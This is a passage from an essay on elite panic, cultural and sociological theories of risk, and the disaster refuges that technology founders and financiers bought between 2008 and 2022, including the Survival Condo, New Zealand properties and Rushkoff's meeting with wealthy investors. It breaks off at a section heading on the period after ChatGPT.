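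The main evidence came from the anthrax attacks of 2001, when someone posted letters containing the spores of a deadly bacterium to American politicians and journalists. Hughes and Gerberding (2002), in *Anthrax Bioterrorism*, count 22 cases and five deaths. Clarke and Chess's project, described in START's *Effective Organizational Communication During Crises*, compared four places in New Jersey. Hamilton had several cases, Bellmawr had one suspected case, the Monmouth postal centre had two false reports, and Morristown had none. The researchers interviewed more than 50 people, including health officials, doctors, police officers and politicians.

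O'Neill, Calia and colleagues (2007), in *Miscommunication during the Anthrax Attacks*, used 19 interviews to reconstruct the false reports at the Monmouth centre in Eatontown. A local hospital took nasal swabs from worried postal workers, although federal health officials did not recommend this for diagnosis. On 29 October two workers tested positive for *Bacillus*, a large group of bacteria that includes anthrax, and the hospital admitted them. The hospital told the local health officer, but neither told the state health department. A state official was due to reassure staff at a meeting that evening, but had to brief the acting governor instead. When staff asked about their two colleagues, the local officer repeated what the hospital had said. The next day a newspaper put the story on its front page and CNN briefly picked it up. On 31 October the state laboratory found that neither worker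 had anthrax.

This shows officials spreading a false alarm, but it is weak evidence that any of them panicked. O'Neill and colleagues looked for the cause in how the organisations worked, and the health officer seems to have been badly informed and too candid. The workers did not stampede either. Their union asked a court to close the building until tests showed it was safe, and lost. Chess and Clarke (2007) found in *Facilitation of Risk Communication During the Anthrax Attacks of 2001* that officials elsewhere in the state who already knew and trusted each other communicated better with the public.

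Public anxiety about anthrax mostly took the form of questions. In *Call-Tracking Data and the Public Health Response to Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax*, Mott, Treadwell and colleagues (2002) analysed 11,063 calls to the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC) and found that 58 per cent were about vaccines. Officials did withhold information, though sometimes for reasons unrelated to panic. According to The Nation's *The Anthrax Fumble*, the FBI did not let the CDC examine one contaminated letter on 12 October because it was treating the letter as evidence of a crime. If the CDC had examined it, the Hamilton postal centre might have closed sooner.

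Establishing that an elite panicked is even harder. In mid-October 2001 the leaders of the House of Representatives sent members home while the Senate went on meeting, and a New York newspaper called them wimps. Inspectors later found anthrax spores in House offices too. A critic who calls the departure panic has to show that it was excessive given what the leaders knew that day, which is the standard disaster researchers insist on before they say a crowd panicked.

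Clarke and Chess called their argument "evocative, not definitive". They had collected examples of officials behaving badly, which cannot show how often officials behave well. The anthrax project concluded that the idea of elite panic needed more research. Quarantelli had decided that "panic" was too vague a word for social science, even when applied to crowds.

Jesse Walker's Reason article, *The Swine Flu Panic That Wasn't*, raises a different objection, that elite panic often looks like opportunism. In 2009 Egypt ordered the slaughter of all its pigs because of swine flu, although experts said this was useless. The government may have been frightened, or it may have used the flu as an excuse to ruin Christian pig farmers. Greer (2021), in *Scrap the Myth of Panic*, adds that leaders can take credit for preventing a panic that was never likely, and can blame the crowd when their own response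 fails. Because officials may talk about panic for their own benefit, their words alone do not show what they feel.

### Tierney, Solnit and New Orleans

Kathleen Tierney, a sociologist then at the University of Colorado, listed more specific features of elite panic. They include fear of social disorder, fear of the poor, minorities and immigrants, a preoccupation with looting, readiness to use deadly force, and acting on rumour. Her list is easier to test than the general idea that elites panic, because investigators can check whether an order was based on a rumour and whether troops had permission to shoot.

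The official response to Hurricane Katrina in New Orleans closely fits this explanation. On 31 August 2005, two days after the hurricane struck, Mayor Ray Nagin ordered 1,500 police officers to stop searching for survivors and deal with looters. Governor Kathleen Blanco said that soldiers back from Iraq knew how to shoot and kill, and that she expected they would. Nagin later told a television audience that hooligans were killing and raping people in the Superdome, the stadium where thousands had taken shelter. Reporters who checked found that ten people had died in the stadium and the convention centre, only one of whom appeared to have been murdered.

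On 4 September police officers shot six unarmed civilians on the Danziger Bridge, killing two. Officers from the suburb of Gretna turned back people trying to walk out of the city across another bridge. Wen (2025) argues that the concern with looting took resources away from rescue and gave cover to white vigilantes who attacked black residents. Wen also argues that elites later used the disaster to rebuild the city in their own interests. This last claim fits Walker's explanation as well as Tierney's, because people can profit from a disaster without having been afraid during it.

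*Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006) concluded that the news media greatly exaggerated the looting and lawlessness after Hurricane Katrina, treating them at first as civil unrest and later as urban warfare. According to the SEJ, an association of environmental journalists, the three researchers read two weeks of coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the New Orleans *Times-Picayune*. Newspaper coverage cannot establish how much crime there was, but the criminologists Kelly Frailing and Dee Wood Harper compared police records and found that the burglary rate rose sharply after Katrina, more than after the hurricanes of 1947 and 1965. Their rate for Katrina depends on an estimate of how many people were still in the city. Officials faced real looting, but not the mass murder they described, and they moved police away from people who were drowning.

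An essay published by the Social Science Research Council called the shift from relief to law enforcement in New Orleans "strikingly anomalous" compared with other disasters. If so, New Orleans, the most famous example of elite panic, is a poor guide to how officials usually behave.

Rebecca Solnit, an American essayist, brought these ideas to a wide audience in *A Paradise Built in Hell* (2009). She told Taylor, in an interview in *devouring babies raw and tearing up grandmothers with our bare hands*, that elites believe human nature is selfish and that only their power restrains everyone else. She wondered whether they were describing themselves. That is speculation, and her book does not measure what elites believe. But she also called their fear of urban insurrection valid. After the Mexico City earthquake of 1985, residents organised their own rescues, and many turned against the party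 that had governed Mexico since 1929. SSRC's *An Imperfect Storm* also observes that disasters have often challenged governments and sometimes brought them down. A president may therefore be right to think that a disaster threatens his job, even if he is wrong to expect a savage mob.

### From officials to buyers of refuges

The theory of elite panic concerns people in charge during a disaster, whereas a fund manager who buys a ranch has no crowd to manage and may buy it twenty years before anything happens. Gagyi, writing in the Hungarian journal *Fordulat*, summarises Solnit as linking the dark view of disasters to people who have the most to lose and enough power to hope to restore their position. That description would fit wealthy people as well as officials. But a buyer must also hold this view in quiet times, without rumours to prompt it, and must expect the police and army to fail,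 whereas the officials in New Orleans relied on them. He also needs the money to leave and some reason to trust his neighbours at the ranch.

Some rich people did act out of fear of other people during Katrina. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that James Reiss, a businessman who also chaired the city's transit authority, had flown guards from an Israeli security firm into his gated street by helicopter. Like the sponsors of the Seventh Regiment's armory, he paid for force, but his guards worked only for him and his neighbours.

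Other preparations have little to do with crowds. Carrigan (2017), in *Elites preparing for disaster*, quotes Naomi Klein's description of luxury flats in New York with generators, private water pumps and thirteen-foot floodgates. Developers were selling protection against another storm like Sandy, which flooded the city in 2012, though Carrigan suspects that some buyers were also showing off. The design of the flats suggests that residents expected flooding and a power cut, and they meant to stay in Manhattan, among about 1.6 million other people.

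### Cultural theory: each group selects its dangers

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that because nobody can worry about every danger, people choose which ones to fear in ways that support their way of life. The Lele of central Africa suffered from many tropical diseases but worried chiefly about lightning, barrenness and bronchitis, which they blamed on particular kinds of wrongdoing. Douglas and Wildavsky thought modern Americans did something similar, and that environmental groups stressed pollution partly because an outside threat helped hold their members together.

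Later versions of the theory sort ways of life by how strongly people belong to a group and how much rules govern what they do.

| Way of life | Ties to a group | Rules on conduct | What its members tend to fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Strong | Strict | Crime, disobedience, disorder |
| Egalitarianism | Strong | Loose | Pollution, large companies, new technology |
| Individualism | Weak | Loose | Regulation, taxes, a debased currency |
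| Fatalism | Weak | Strict | No consistent danger, since precautions seem pointless |

A new machine should therefore frighten some groups but not others, however dangerous it is. An entrepreneur who lives by free exchange should be relaxed about inventions but worried about the state. The retreaters of the 1970s fit this prediction well, because many were libertarians who feared what the government would do to the dollar. In his fieldwork, Mitchell found survivalists whose fears matched whatever they already owned, and they fit the prediction less well.

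Surveys give the theory modest support. Karl Dake, who worked with Wildavsky, found in California around 1990 that people who gave individualist answers worried less about technology and those who gave egalitarian answers worried more. Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1998), in *A Quantitative Test of the Cultural Theory of Risk Perceptions*, questioned 129 people in Norwich, England. Most did not clearly fit any one type, and their outlooks were only weakly linked to their fears. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that answers to such questions usually explained no more than about a tenth of the variation in how people judged risks.

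Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested whether people worry more when they understand more, a belief that matters for the technology account. In *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks*, they gave 1,540 American adults questions on science and arithmetic and asked how serious a risk climate change was. People with higher scores were slightly less worried on average. The gap in worry between egalitarians and people with hierarchical and individualist values was also widest among the high scorers. The study was not about new technology, and few of the participants can have been very rich, but the result is a reason to doubt that technical knowledge by itself produces fear.

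Cultural theory is weakest at explaining when fears rise and fall. The American shelter boom began in the summer of 1961 and was over within a year, though people's ways of life had not changed in that time. Values may help explain who responded to Kennedy's speech, but not why the response came that summer and faded so soon.

### Risk society: industry manufactures danger

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck published *Risk Society* in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl nuclear accident. He argued that industrial countries had become so good at producing wealth that their politics was turning to the dangers produced with it, such as radiation and toxic chemicals. People cannot see many of these dangers and need scientists to detect them, so the public depends on the same experts whose work helped create the hazard. A reactor accident also raises questions of blame that an earthquake does not,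 because somebody decided to build the reactor.

Of the theories here, Beck's fits the technology account best. He predicts that fear will grow as industry creates larger hazards, and especially when an accident or a scientific finding makes one visible. Nuclear weapons are the kind of hazard he describes. But his theory has trouble explaining refuges. He wrote that "Poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic," meaning that pollution eventually reaches the people who profit from it. If the rich cannot escape, they have little reason to buy a bunker, even though they have good reason to fear technology.

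Beck admitted that money can buy some safety, and his critics think it buys a lot. Freudenburg (2008) attributes floods on the Mississippi and the damage from Katrina to building projects that benefited a few people and exposed many to danger. He remarks that much of this building counts as economic development only if development means taking money from the bottom 95 per cent and giving it to the top 5. Fallout shelters suited families with suburban houses. When dangers are this unequal, a refuge can be worth buying even against industrial hazards.

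Beck also thought that the largest modern hazards were uninsurable. American law has limited nuclear operators' liability since 1957 because private insurers would not cover the full cost of a bad accident. This could explain apocalypse insurance without assuming unusual fear, since people who cannot buy a policy against an event may build their own protection if they have the money.

The usual historical objection to Beck is that the past was more dangerous. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population, and no industrial accident has come close. Beck could answer that he was writing about where danger comes from and who is to blame, not how many people die. His prediction about timing would still fail, because most Americans stopped building shelters while the Soviet arsenal was still growing.

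### Turchin: inequality and too many elites

Peter Turchin, who trained as a biologist and now studies history with mathematical models, looks for the causes of disorder itself. In *Ages of Discord* (2016) he built on work by the sociologist Jack Goldstone. Turchin argued that American society becomes unstable when wages lag behind economic growth, when too many ambitious people compete for too few positions of wealth or power, and when the state is in debt and distrusted. He combined these pressures into an index of political stress:

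Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

MMP is the potential for mass mobilisation, which rises as wages fall behind output, as more people live in cities, and as more people are in their twenties. EMP is the potential for mobilisation among elites, which rises with the number of elites and would-be elites and the competition between them. SFD is the state's financial distress, which he measured by its debt and by public distrust. Because he multiplied the three terms, moderate pressures can combine into a serious one. If each term rises by half, the index rises to about 3.4 times its previous level (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5).

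This formula has no separate term for new technology. A machine that lowers wages would raise MMP, and one that creates a new class of rich people might raise EMP, but both effects could take decades. The theory suggests that the very rich should worry about each other as well as the poor. Frustrated members of the elite, such as lawyers without good careers, can lead a popular movement and use it to take power. A rich person who expects this would do better to hold assets abroad than to build a fence to keep out the poor.

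Turchin's theory fits the decades after 1877, when fortunes and unrest grew together. In 2010 he forecast in *Nature* that American instability would peak around 2020, and the riots of that year and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 seemed to support the forecast. But a single success is limited evidence, especially since he had not specified in advance how much violence would count as one.

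In Turchin's data, political violence in the United States peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970. The 1970 peak is a serious difficulty for his theory because wages were high and inequality was low. He explains that peak with a second, shorter cycle of about fifty years, in which people who have lived through violence avoid it and their children do not. That cycle should also have produced a peak around 1820, but none occurred. A historian can fit two cycles of different lengths to many dates after the event. The survivalist movement of the late 1970s is a similar problem for the theory, since it also grew when inequality was low.

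Even where the theory correctly predicts unrest, the rich may not see it coming, and they may not all respond in the same way.

### Exit, voice and force

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people can respond to the decline of an organisation or country by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and pressing for improvement, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them try voice for longer. The idea came to him in Nigeria, where the state railway remained bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service moved to the lorries, so the railway lost the people who would have complained hardest.

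Rich people can leave a country more easily than most people and have more influence if they stay. When they leave, or stop depending on public services, a government may lose its most effective critics. Hirschman made the same point about parents who move their children from state schools to private ones.

The choice between exit and repair depends partly on what someone owns. A financier can move money abroad in a day, but a landowner cannot move an estate, and many French nobles who left in 1789 lost theirs. Exit is more attractive when repair seems hopeless. One person's gift cannot stop a nuclear war, but a mill owner might reasonably hope that better wages or a public library would reduce the anger in his own town. Turchin thinks that fear of unrest helped persuade American elites to accept reforms between the 1910s and the 1930s. Carnegie's libraries can count as repair too, if fear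 was among his motives. The armories have no obvious place in Hirschman's scheme, because their donors paid for force to keep things as they were.

People can also combine exit and voice. Page, Bartels and Seawright (2013), in *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans*, interviewed 83 rich people in the Chicago area and found that about two-thirds had given money to politics. A donor can also own a refuge abroad, such as a farm in New Zealand. Such a refuge is an exit that its owner has bought but not yet used. It might strengthen his voice, since politicians listen more to a taxpayer who can leave. It could also weaken his interest in fixing problems at home, because he has less to lose if the fixes fail.

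Hirschman first thought that easy exit tends to weaken voice, but he revised this view after 1989. In the summer and autumn of that year, tens of thousands of East Germans left for the West through Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and their departure encouraged those who remained to protest until the government fell. A billionaire who secretly buys a bunker doesn't give others the signal that the emigrants gave by leaving publicly and in large numbers.

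## Refuges of technology founders and financiers, 2008 to 2022

### Whom Osnos interviewed

Much of the public evidence for these years comes from Osnos's *New Yorker* article. He interviewed founders and investors in Silicon Valley, financiers in New York, and people who sold refuges. He was looking for survivalists, so his interviews cannot show how common they were. He also did much of his reporting during the 2016 presidential campaign and the weeks after it, when many Americans were unusually anxious about politics.

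| Person | Preparation | What he feared |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Huffman, chief executive of Reddit | Laser eye surgery, two motorcycles, guns, ammunition, food | A temporary collapse of government |
| Antonio García Martínez, formerly of Facebook | Five wooded acres on an island off the Pacific Northwest, generators, solar panels, ammunition | Chaos in a society that has lost its founding myth |
| Tim Chang, head of a venture capital firm | Packed bags, and rental property that could serve as a refuge | Civil war or a huge earthquake |
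| An unnamed hedge-fund manager | Two houses in New Zealand and the right to live there | At least ten years of political and racial conflict, and a weaker dollar |
| Justin Kan, co-founder of the video site Twitch | A few bags of rice and five tins of tomatoes | The social collapse his friends were predicting |

Huffman was preparing for a temporary collapse of government, which he thought an earthquake, a pandemic or a dirty bomb could each cause. He had worried about this since seeing *Deep Impact*, a 1998 film in which people fleeing a tsunami are trapped in traffic, and he concluded that he would need a motorcycle.

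Most of the others also thought about the aftermath, and especially about other people. García Martínez believed that nobody could hold out alone against roving gangs, so he expected to need a local militia. A partner in another investment firm had already stored food and water when he realized that somebody might take them, and he took archery lessons because he had no guns.

Osnos told Fresh Air that the very rich survivalists he met mostly feared a gradual loss of social stability. They expected to leave the cities once they no longer felt safe there. This explains why so many of their plans depended on aircraft and distant houses, which would be little use in an emergency that gave no warning.

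The unnamed head of a large technology company was worried about a breakdown of the machines that people already relied on, rather than about a new invention becoming too powerful. Like the programmers who prepared for the year 2000, he had technical reasons for his concern. Food deliveries depend on satellite navigation, logistics software and weather forecasts. Those depend on the internet, which depends on a system that translates site names into numerical addresses. In October 2016 hackers attacked a company that ran part of this system and disrupted the internet across North America and western Europe.

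Some of this preparation began well before 2016. Kan heard his friends predict collapse around the 2008 financial crisis, when Huffman was reading Reddit users' worries about mortgages and student debt. Barack Obama's re-election in 2012 increased sales of survival food to conservatives. After Donald Trump won in 2016, a friend at a hedge fund advised Kan to buy land in New Zealand. The friend thought that Trump probably would not become a dictator, but that an escape route would be very valuable if he did.

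Financiers had another reason to worry about institutions. Robert Dugger, the former hedge-fund partner who remembered the New York dinner after September 11, told Osnos that Trump's attacks on the press might spread to the courts. If courts stopped enforcing contracts, people who owned mainly shares, bonds and loans could lose nearly everything, even if there were no riots.

### Hoffman's guess and the fear of a backlash

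Reid Hoffman learned about apocalypse insurance when he told a friend he was going to New Zealand. The friend asked whether the trip was for apocalypse insurance, and Hoffman did not know what he meant.

Reid Hoffman guessed that over half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some "apocalypse insurance", but Evan Osnos had asked him about any hideaway in the United States or abroad, and almost any billionaire's second home could count as one.

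He had better evidence of what his peers feared, because many of them had told him. They wondered whether the country would turn against the rich, or against new technology, as artificial intelligence eliminated more jobs. Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal, called this a fear of "the pitchforks".

The investors mostly feared job losses that had not yet happened. American unemployment was below 5 per cent at the end of 2016, and driverless lorries had put hardly anyone out of work. This gives the technology account some support, because the investors were reacting to what they thought the technology would do. But they also assumed that the unemployed would blame them and that the government would fail to keep order. In a country with generous unemployment pay, they could have expected the same job losses without fearing a mob.

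Robert Johnson, a former managing director of Soros Fund Management, blamed inequality for wealthy people's interest in refuges. In January 2015 he told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos that hedge-fund managers were buying airstrips and farms in places like New Zealand. His neighbours in Greenwich, Connecticut, had included several well-known fund managers, and people in finance kept telling him that one needed a private jet and had to bring the pilot's family, since the pilot might otherwise leave his passengers behind. Naked Capitalism (2017) reports, in an introduction to an article about Johnson, that a former private equity partner had noticed the same solution.

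Johnson thought the escape plans were a symptom of a deeper crisis, and he wanted higher inheritance taxes and more spending on schools, parks and health care. He ran a research institute critical of mainstream economics, so he had his own reasons for reading the plans this way, but he also knew the people making them from years of working with them.

### Sam Altman's supplies

Sam Altman named an attack by artificial intelligence as one way the world might end. In 2016 he was president of Y Combinator, which funds and advises new companies, and co-chairman of OpenAI with Elon Musk. SFist (2016), quoting a *New Yorker* profile, reports that he told people at a start-up that he was a survivalist and that his friends talked about the end of the world when drunk.

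The scenario he explained most fully was a lethal synthetic virus. A Dutch laboratory had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus to make it more contagious, and he thought the chance of someone releasing such a virus within twenty years was no longer zero. The other popular scenarios were an AI that attacks people and a nuclear war over scarce resources. He had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water and Israeli army gas masks, and he could fly to land he had at Big Sur, on the Californian coast.

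Nothing on the list would do much against a hostile AI, but some items could help in other disasters. Potassium iodide would be useful after a nuclear explosion because it keeps radioactive iodine out of the thyroid gland. Gas masks with the right filters might give some protection against germs, and antibiotics could treat bacterial infections that follow a virus, though not the virus itself. Guns and gold were standard advice in the 1970s.

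That does not show that Altman took the AI scenario less seriously than the others, since there may have been nothing useful to buy. He was also helping to run OpenAI, whose stated purpose was to make AI safe and beneficial, so he may have put his effort into prevention, although the work also offered him influence and was interesting.

Altman soon played the subject down in an email to Business Insider. He said most of his friends did not expect the world to end, but thought technology made it more volatile and that there was "some tiny amount of tail risk worth planning for" (a very small chance of an extreme outcome). He said Big Sur was his favourite place anyway, that the supplies appealed to "little boy survival fantasies", and that he did not expect to use them. He had just read a profile that made him look eccentric, so he had a motive to sound relaxed.

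Mark O'Connell reached a similar conclusion about less wealthy preppers in *Notes from an Apocalypse*. According to Poole (2020), in *Dreaming of the end of the world*, O'Connell thought they were preparing for their fantasies, not their fears. If that is also true of some rich men, they may stock gas masks more as a hobby than because they expect a catastrophe.

### The Survival Condo

After the attacks of 2001, the US federal government resumed spending on emergency bunkers it had neglected since the Cold War. Larry Hall, who had worked on computer networks for defence contractors, read about this and wondered what officials knew that he did not. In 2008 he bought a disused missile silo north of Wichita, Kansas, for $300,000. By 2012 he had spent about $20 million converting it into the Survival Condo, which has twelve private flats and room for 75 people. A whole floor cost $3 million.

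The building has a swimming pool, a classroom, an operating table and video screens in place of windows. In a crisis every adult would have to work four hours a day, and nobody could leave without permission. Residents could lock somebody up in a bare room with a toilet. Some survivalists who resented a refuge for the rich had threatened to seize the silo, and Hall told Osnos that they could waste as much ammunition as they liked. The building also has an armoury and a sniper post.

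The silo suits a disaster that makes life above ground dangerous for months but leaves people time to get to Kansas. Its concrete would keep out fallout and withstand a nuclear explosion some distance away. Residents could also wait out a long power cut, or an epidemic if none of them arrived infected. The silo would be much less useful against a government that wanted to confiscate property, because it is advertised on a website. Its defences against a crowd depend on the guards.

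The bunker's supplies were less certain than its walls. Hall said it would have enough stored food and fuel for five years, after which residents could stay indefinitely by raising fish in tanks and growing vegetables indoors. When Osnos visited in late 2016, the food store was unfinished and held mostly tins. Rushkoff (2022), in *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, adds that a farm can throw out contaminated soil and start again, but people in a sealed bunker cannot get more soil.

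Owners could also have trouble reaching the silo. Hall's armoured lorries would collect them from up to 400 miles away, but Tyler Allen, the buyer who feared social conflict, lived in Florida, well over a thousand miles away. Allen told Osnos that if a dirty bomb exploded in Miami, most people would stay at home or watch the news in bars, and he would have 48 hours to get out. He also suspected that somebody had deliberately let Ebola into the country to weaken the population. The Silicon Valley argument that a refuge is insurance against a small risk therefore does not describe how every buyer reasoned.

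### New Zealand

Peter Thiel, who founded PayPal with Levchin and others, made New Zealand famous as a refuge for billionaires. The government made him a citizen in 2011, although he had never lived there. According to the Associated Press's *Peter Thiel became New Zealand citizen in California in 2011*, officials held a private ceremony for him at the consulate in Santa Monica, California. *Who is Peter Thiel?* (2017), a profile by the public broadcaster RNZ, reports that he had spent 12 days in the country when he applied, while applicants normally need more than 1,300 days over five years.

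Peter Thiel based his application for New Zealand citizenship on his work as an entrepreneur and philanthropist, so it is not evidence that he feared catastrophe. Sam Altman, however, regarded Thiel's house in New Zealand as a refuge. His backup plan for a pandemic was to fly there with Thiel.

In 2015 Thiel bought 193 hectares beside Lake Wānaka for $13.5 million, according to The Wānaka App, a local news service. He wanted to build a 330-metre-long, grass-roofed lodge there for up to 30 guests. A planning panel refused permission in 2022, partly because walkers on a nearby public path would see too much of the lodge, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Thiel appeals consent decision*. Queenstown Lakes District Council's *Costs decision against QLDC in Damper Bay case* (2024) records that the Environment Court also refused permission. The lodge's size and visibility make it an unlikely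 design for a hideout. The refusals also show that a rich foreigner who seeks refuge in a well-governed country cannot always get round its planning laws.

Many other Americans considered moving to New Zealand after Trump's election, but few of them can have been billionaires. Tapaleao (2016), in *13,000 Americans register interest in moving to NZ*, reports that 13,401 registered with the immigration service between 9 and 16 November 2016, more than 17 times the usual 750 or so a week. Registering did not commit them to anything, and an immigration official stressed that it was different from applying for a visa. In the year to June 2016, the country had approved only 1,288 Americans for residence. Fortune (2018) reports that 2,127 American residents moved there in 2017.

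Applications for citizenship also rose, by 70 per cent in the twelve weeks after the election. The Daily Beast gives the number of applications as 170. According to SBS's *Surge in US applications for New Zealand citizenship*, most Americans have to live in New Zealand for five years before they can apply. Most of these applicants must therefore have moved there while Obama was president.

Foreign purchases of New Zealand land had started rising before the election. Osnos reports that foreigners bought almost 1,400 square miles in the first ten months of 2016. NZ Herald gives the official figure as 357,318 hectares, up from 65,838 in the same months of 2015. But these totals include purchases by farming and forestry companies. The largest freehold purchase of 2016 was an Australian deal for commercial forest. American buyers accounted for 40 per cent of approved land sales between 2013 and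 2015. *US largest overseas buyers of NZ land, KPMG study finds* (Mitson, 2016) reports that the accountancy firm KPMG thought forestry was the main reason.

About a thousand foreigners obtained residence in New Zealand over six years by investing at least $1 million, according to Osnos. This is a better measure of wealthy migration, but it covers every nationality, and people invest in the country for many reasons.

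### What the pandemic tested

On 19 March 2020 New Zealand closed its border to almost everyone except citizens, residents and their close families. Thiel could have entered on his New Zealand passport. A friend travelling with him, as Altman had planned to do, would ordinarily have needed an exemption, as would an American who owned a house there but had no right of residence. Google's co-founder Larry Page entered during the closure to get medical treatment for his child. Officials then approved his residence as an investor within weeks, while other applicants had been waiting for months or years.

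The pandemic therefore showed that legal status could matter more than land, and that money sometimes helped people obtain that status. It was a poor test of bunkers because electricity, banks and food deliveries kept working in rich countries, although shops ran short of some goods. An ordinary house in the country was therefore usually enough for a family that wanted to avoid infection. New Zealand was also attractive because its government was controlling the disease, so it was not serving as a refuge from failed government.

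Demand for remote property rose. Rushkoff cites a *New York Times* report that agents selling private islands could not keep up with inquiries, some from people who wanted enough land to grow food. He points out that small islands rely on boats and aircraft for basic supplies. An owner who moves to one to become independent may therefore depend more on other people's work than he did in the city.

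### *The Sovereign Individual*

Thiel has called *The Sovereign Individual* (1997) the most influential book he has read. James Dale Davidson, an American anti-tax campaigner who published investment newsletters, wrote it with William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times*. They argued that governments can tax people heavily because most wealth consists of things a state can find and seize, such as land and factories. They expected information technology to let the rich earn money anywhere and hold it in encrypted digital form. Because this wealth would be difficult and expensive to seize, states would have to compete for wealthy residents by offering them lower taxes.

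Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected welfare states to collapse as a result. They predicted that a "cognitive elite" would live beyond the reach of ordinary politics, that automated agents would replace many workers, and that the losers would hate the winners. They were optimistic about technology but feared voters, and in the book they told readers to arrange their citizenship, residence and assets before the trouble came. Harry Browne had offered similar advice in his seminars thirty years earlier, when the danger was the printing of dollars.

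Gane and Burrows (2026), in *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, treat *The Sovereign Individual* as a programme for helping a small elite escape its obligations to democratic society, with AI as one of the tools. They quote Thiel's 2009 statement that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. In a preface to the book's 2020 edition, Thiel called cryptocurrency libertarian and AI communist, because AI favours central control. Yet he had backed OpenAI and co-founded Palantir, a data company that sells to governments.

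Gane and Burrows say they are tracing affinities between ideas and events, and have not shown that the book caused anything. Elsewhere in the essay, they write that the book "demonstrably shaped" the choices of people who acted on it, a stronger claim than their method supports. Thiel might have wanted a second passport and lower taxes even if he had never read the book.

Palantir's government contracts also fit poorly with the idea that Thiel wants to leave the state behind. Gane and Burrows answer that he and his allies oppose democratic control of government but are happy to profit from government itself. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because avoiding the state and selling to it would both count as confirmation.

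### Rushkoff and the five investors

Douglas Rushkoff, who writes about digital technology, accepted a fee to speak to some very wealthy people at a desert resort. He expected an audience, but five men from technology investing and hedge funds, at least two of them billionaires, sat around a table and questioned him. They asked whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from climate change, whether biological warfare was a greater threat, and whether a shelter needed its own air supply.

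The chief executive of a brokerage house, who had nearly finished his bunker, asked how he could keep control of his guards after "the event", the group's name for whatever disaster came. Another man had arranged for a dozen Navy SEALs to come to his compound on a signal, but he did not know how he would pay them once money was worthless. The men discussed putting secret combination locks on the food stores, making the guards wear disciplinary collars, and using robots that might replace them. Rushkoff advised the men to treat their guards well now, and they rolled their eyes.

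Dugger's dinner companions had faced the same problem about sixteen years earlier, when a sceptical guest asked about the pilot's family. Wealthy people who fear a breakdown of order need others to protect them, and then have to fear their protectors too. In the desert, technology appeared partly as a remedy, because a robot guard would not choose its own leader.

Rushkoff based a broader theory on the meeting. He calls the men's outlook "The Mindset", the belief that people with enough money and technology can escape the harm they caused in getting rich. In *Escape Fantasies of the Tech Billionaires* (2022), he links it to atheism, faith in technical solutions, fear of nature and women, and the habit of treating human relationships as markets. He also attributes plans to colonize Mars and upload minds to computers to this outlook.

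Rushkoff's account of the meeting is more useful than the theory. Nobody else has confirmed what was said, and the five men were not a representative sample, but their questions about guards are specific and fit what other preppers told Osnos. The claim that their own businesses will bring about the disaster is Rushkoff's, and he doesn't report any of the men making it. Hoffman's evidence supports this claim better, because investors told Hoffman that they feared a reaction against technology they were funding.

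Rushkoff also describes J. C. Cole, a former head of the American chamber of commerce in Latvia, who was developing guarded farms near New York. A $3 million investment would buy a refuge and a share in a network of local farms meant to make food shortages less likely. Nobody had invested. Rushkoff thinks most billionaire preppers do not want to get along with a community of farmers, but potential investors may instead have doubted that the farms would make money.

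### Levchin's objection

Levchin knew the preppers well, but he told Osnos that prepping was one of the few things about Silicon Valley that put him off, because preppers assumed that the Valley's leaders were giants who would be spared the results of their own mistakes. When someone at a party mentioned a revolt against the rich, he asked how much they had given to the local homeless shelter. He thought that the gap between rich and poor was the real danger and that the other fears were artificial.

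His question is a good challenge to someone who fears a mob, but not to someone who fears a virus. Even the person who fears a mob has more incentive to buy a refuge than to donate. Giving $5 million to homeless shelters would help many people but barely change the chance of a national uprising, while all the protection from a $5 million farm in New Zealand would go to his own family. Every rich person could reason this way and buy a farm, although they would all be safer if they all paid for better public services. Johnson's inheritance tax would address this by making everyone contribute.

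Dugger said that many of his colleagues knew the only real solution was to fix the problem, and that they gave money to good causes while also investing in ways to escape. Levchin could still object that donors with a means of escape may not try very hard to fix the problem.

Stewart Brand, who published the *Whole Earth Catalog* and had tried survivalism in the 1970s, doubted the premise. He told Osnos that he was more impressed by how well societies recover. The world had got through the financial crisis, an Ebola outbreak and Japan's tsunami and nuclear accident without collapsing. These recoveries are good reasons to distrust predictions that any large shock will end in chaos, but they are weaker evidence about a much larger shock.

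### What set off the fear, and what people bought

Political and financial concerns prompted most of the preparation that can be dated. Kan's friends were predicting collapse in 2008, several years before the advances in machine learning that made investors worry about jobs. García Martínez bought his land during the 2016 campaign. Altman is the main exception, since he traced his fear of a synthetic virus to a particular experiment. Hedge-fund managers had no special knowledge of AI, yet they were buying farms and airstrips by 2015, so technical expertise cannot have been the only cause.

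Founders and financiers usually feared a mob, a failed government or a hostile one. The mob imagined in Silicon Valley included unemployed drivers, which was new, but the fear of mobs was already familiar in Jay Gould's time. That older fear partly supports the borrowed-scenario account. Investors also expected job losses to be dangerous only in a country already unequal and divided, which supports the disorder account.

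Wealth and publicity also remain a possible explanation, because there is no earlier figure to compare with Hoffman's guess, and Thiel's citizenship and Osnos's article brought the subject far more publicity.

The refuges relied mostly on distance for protection. Peter Campbell, who ran a construction company in New Zealand, told Osnos that American clients generally decided after arriving that they did not need an underground shelter. They asked him for helipads and for advice on which land would stay above the rising sea.

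## Refuges and stated fears since the AI boom began

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a few months people with no interest in computing were arguing about artificial intelligence. If AI frightens the rich into buying refuges, they should have bought more after that date, or at least given different reasons for it.

### Zuckerberg, Altman, Sutskever and Thiel

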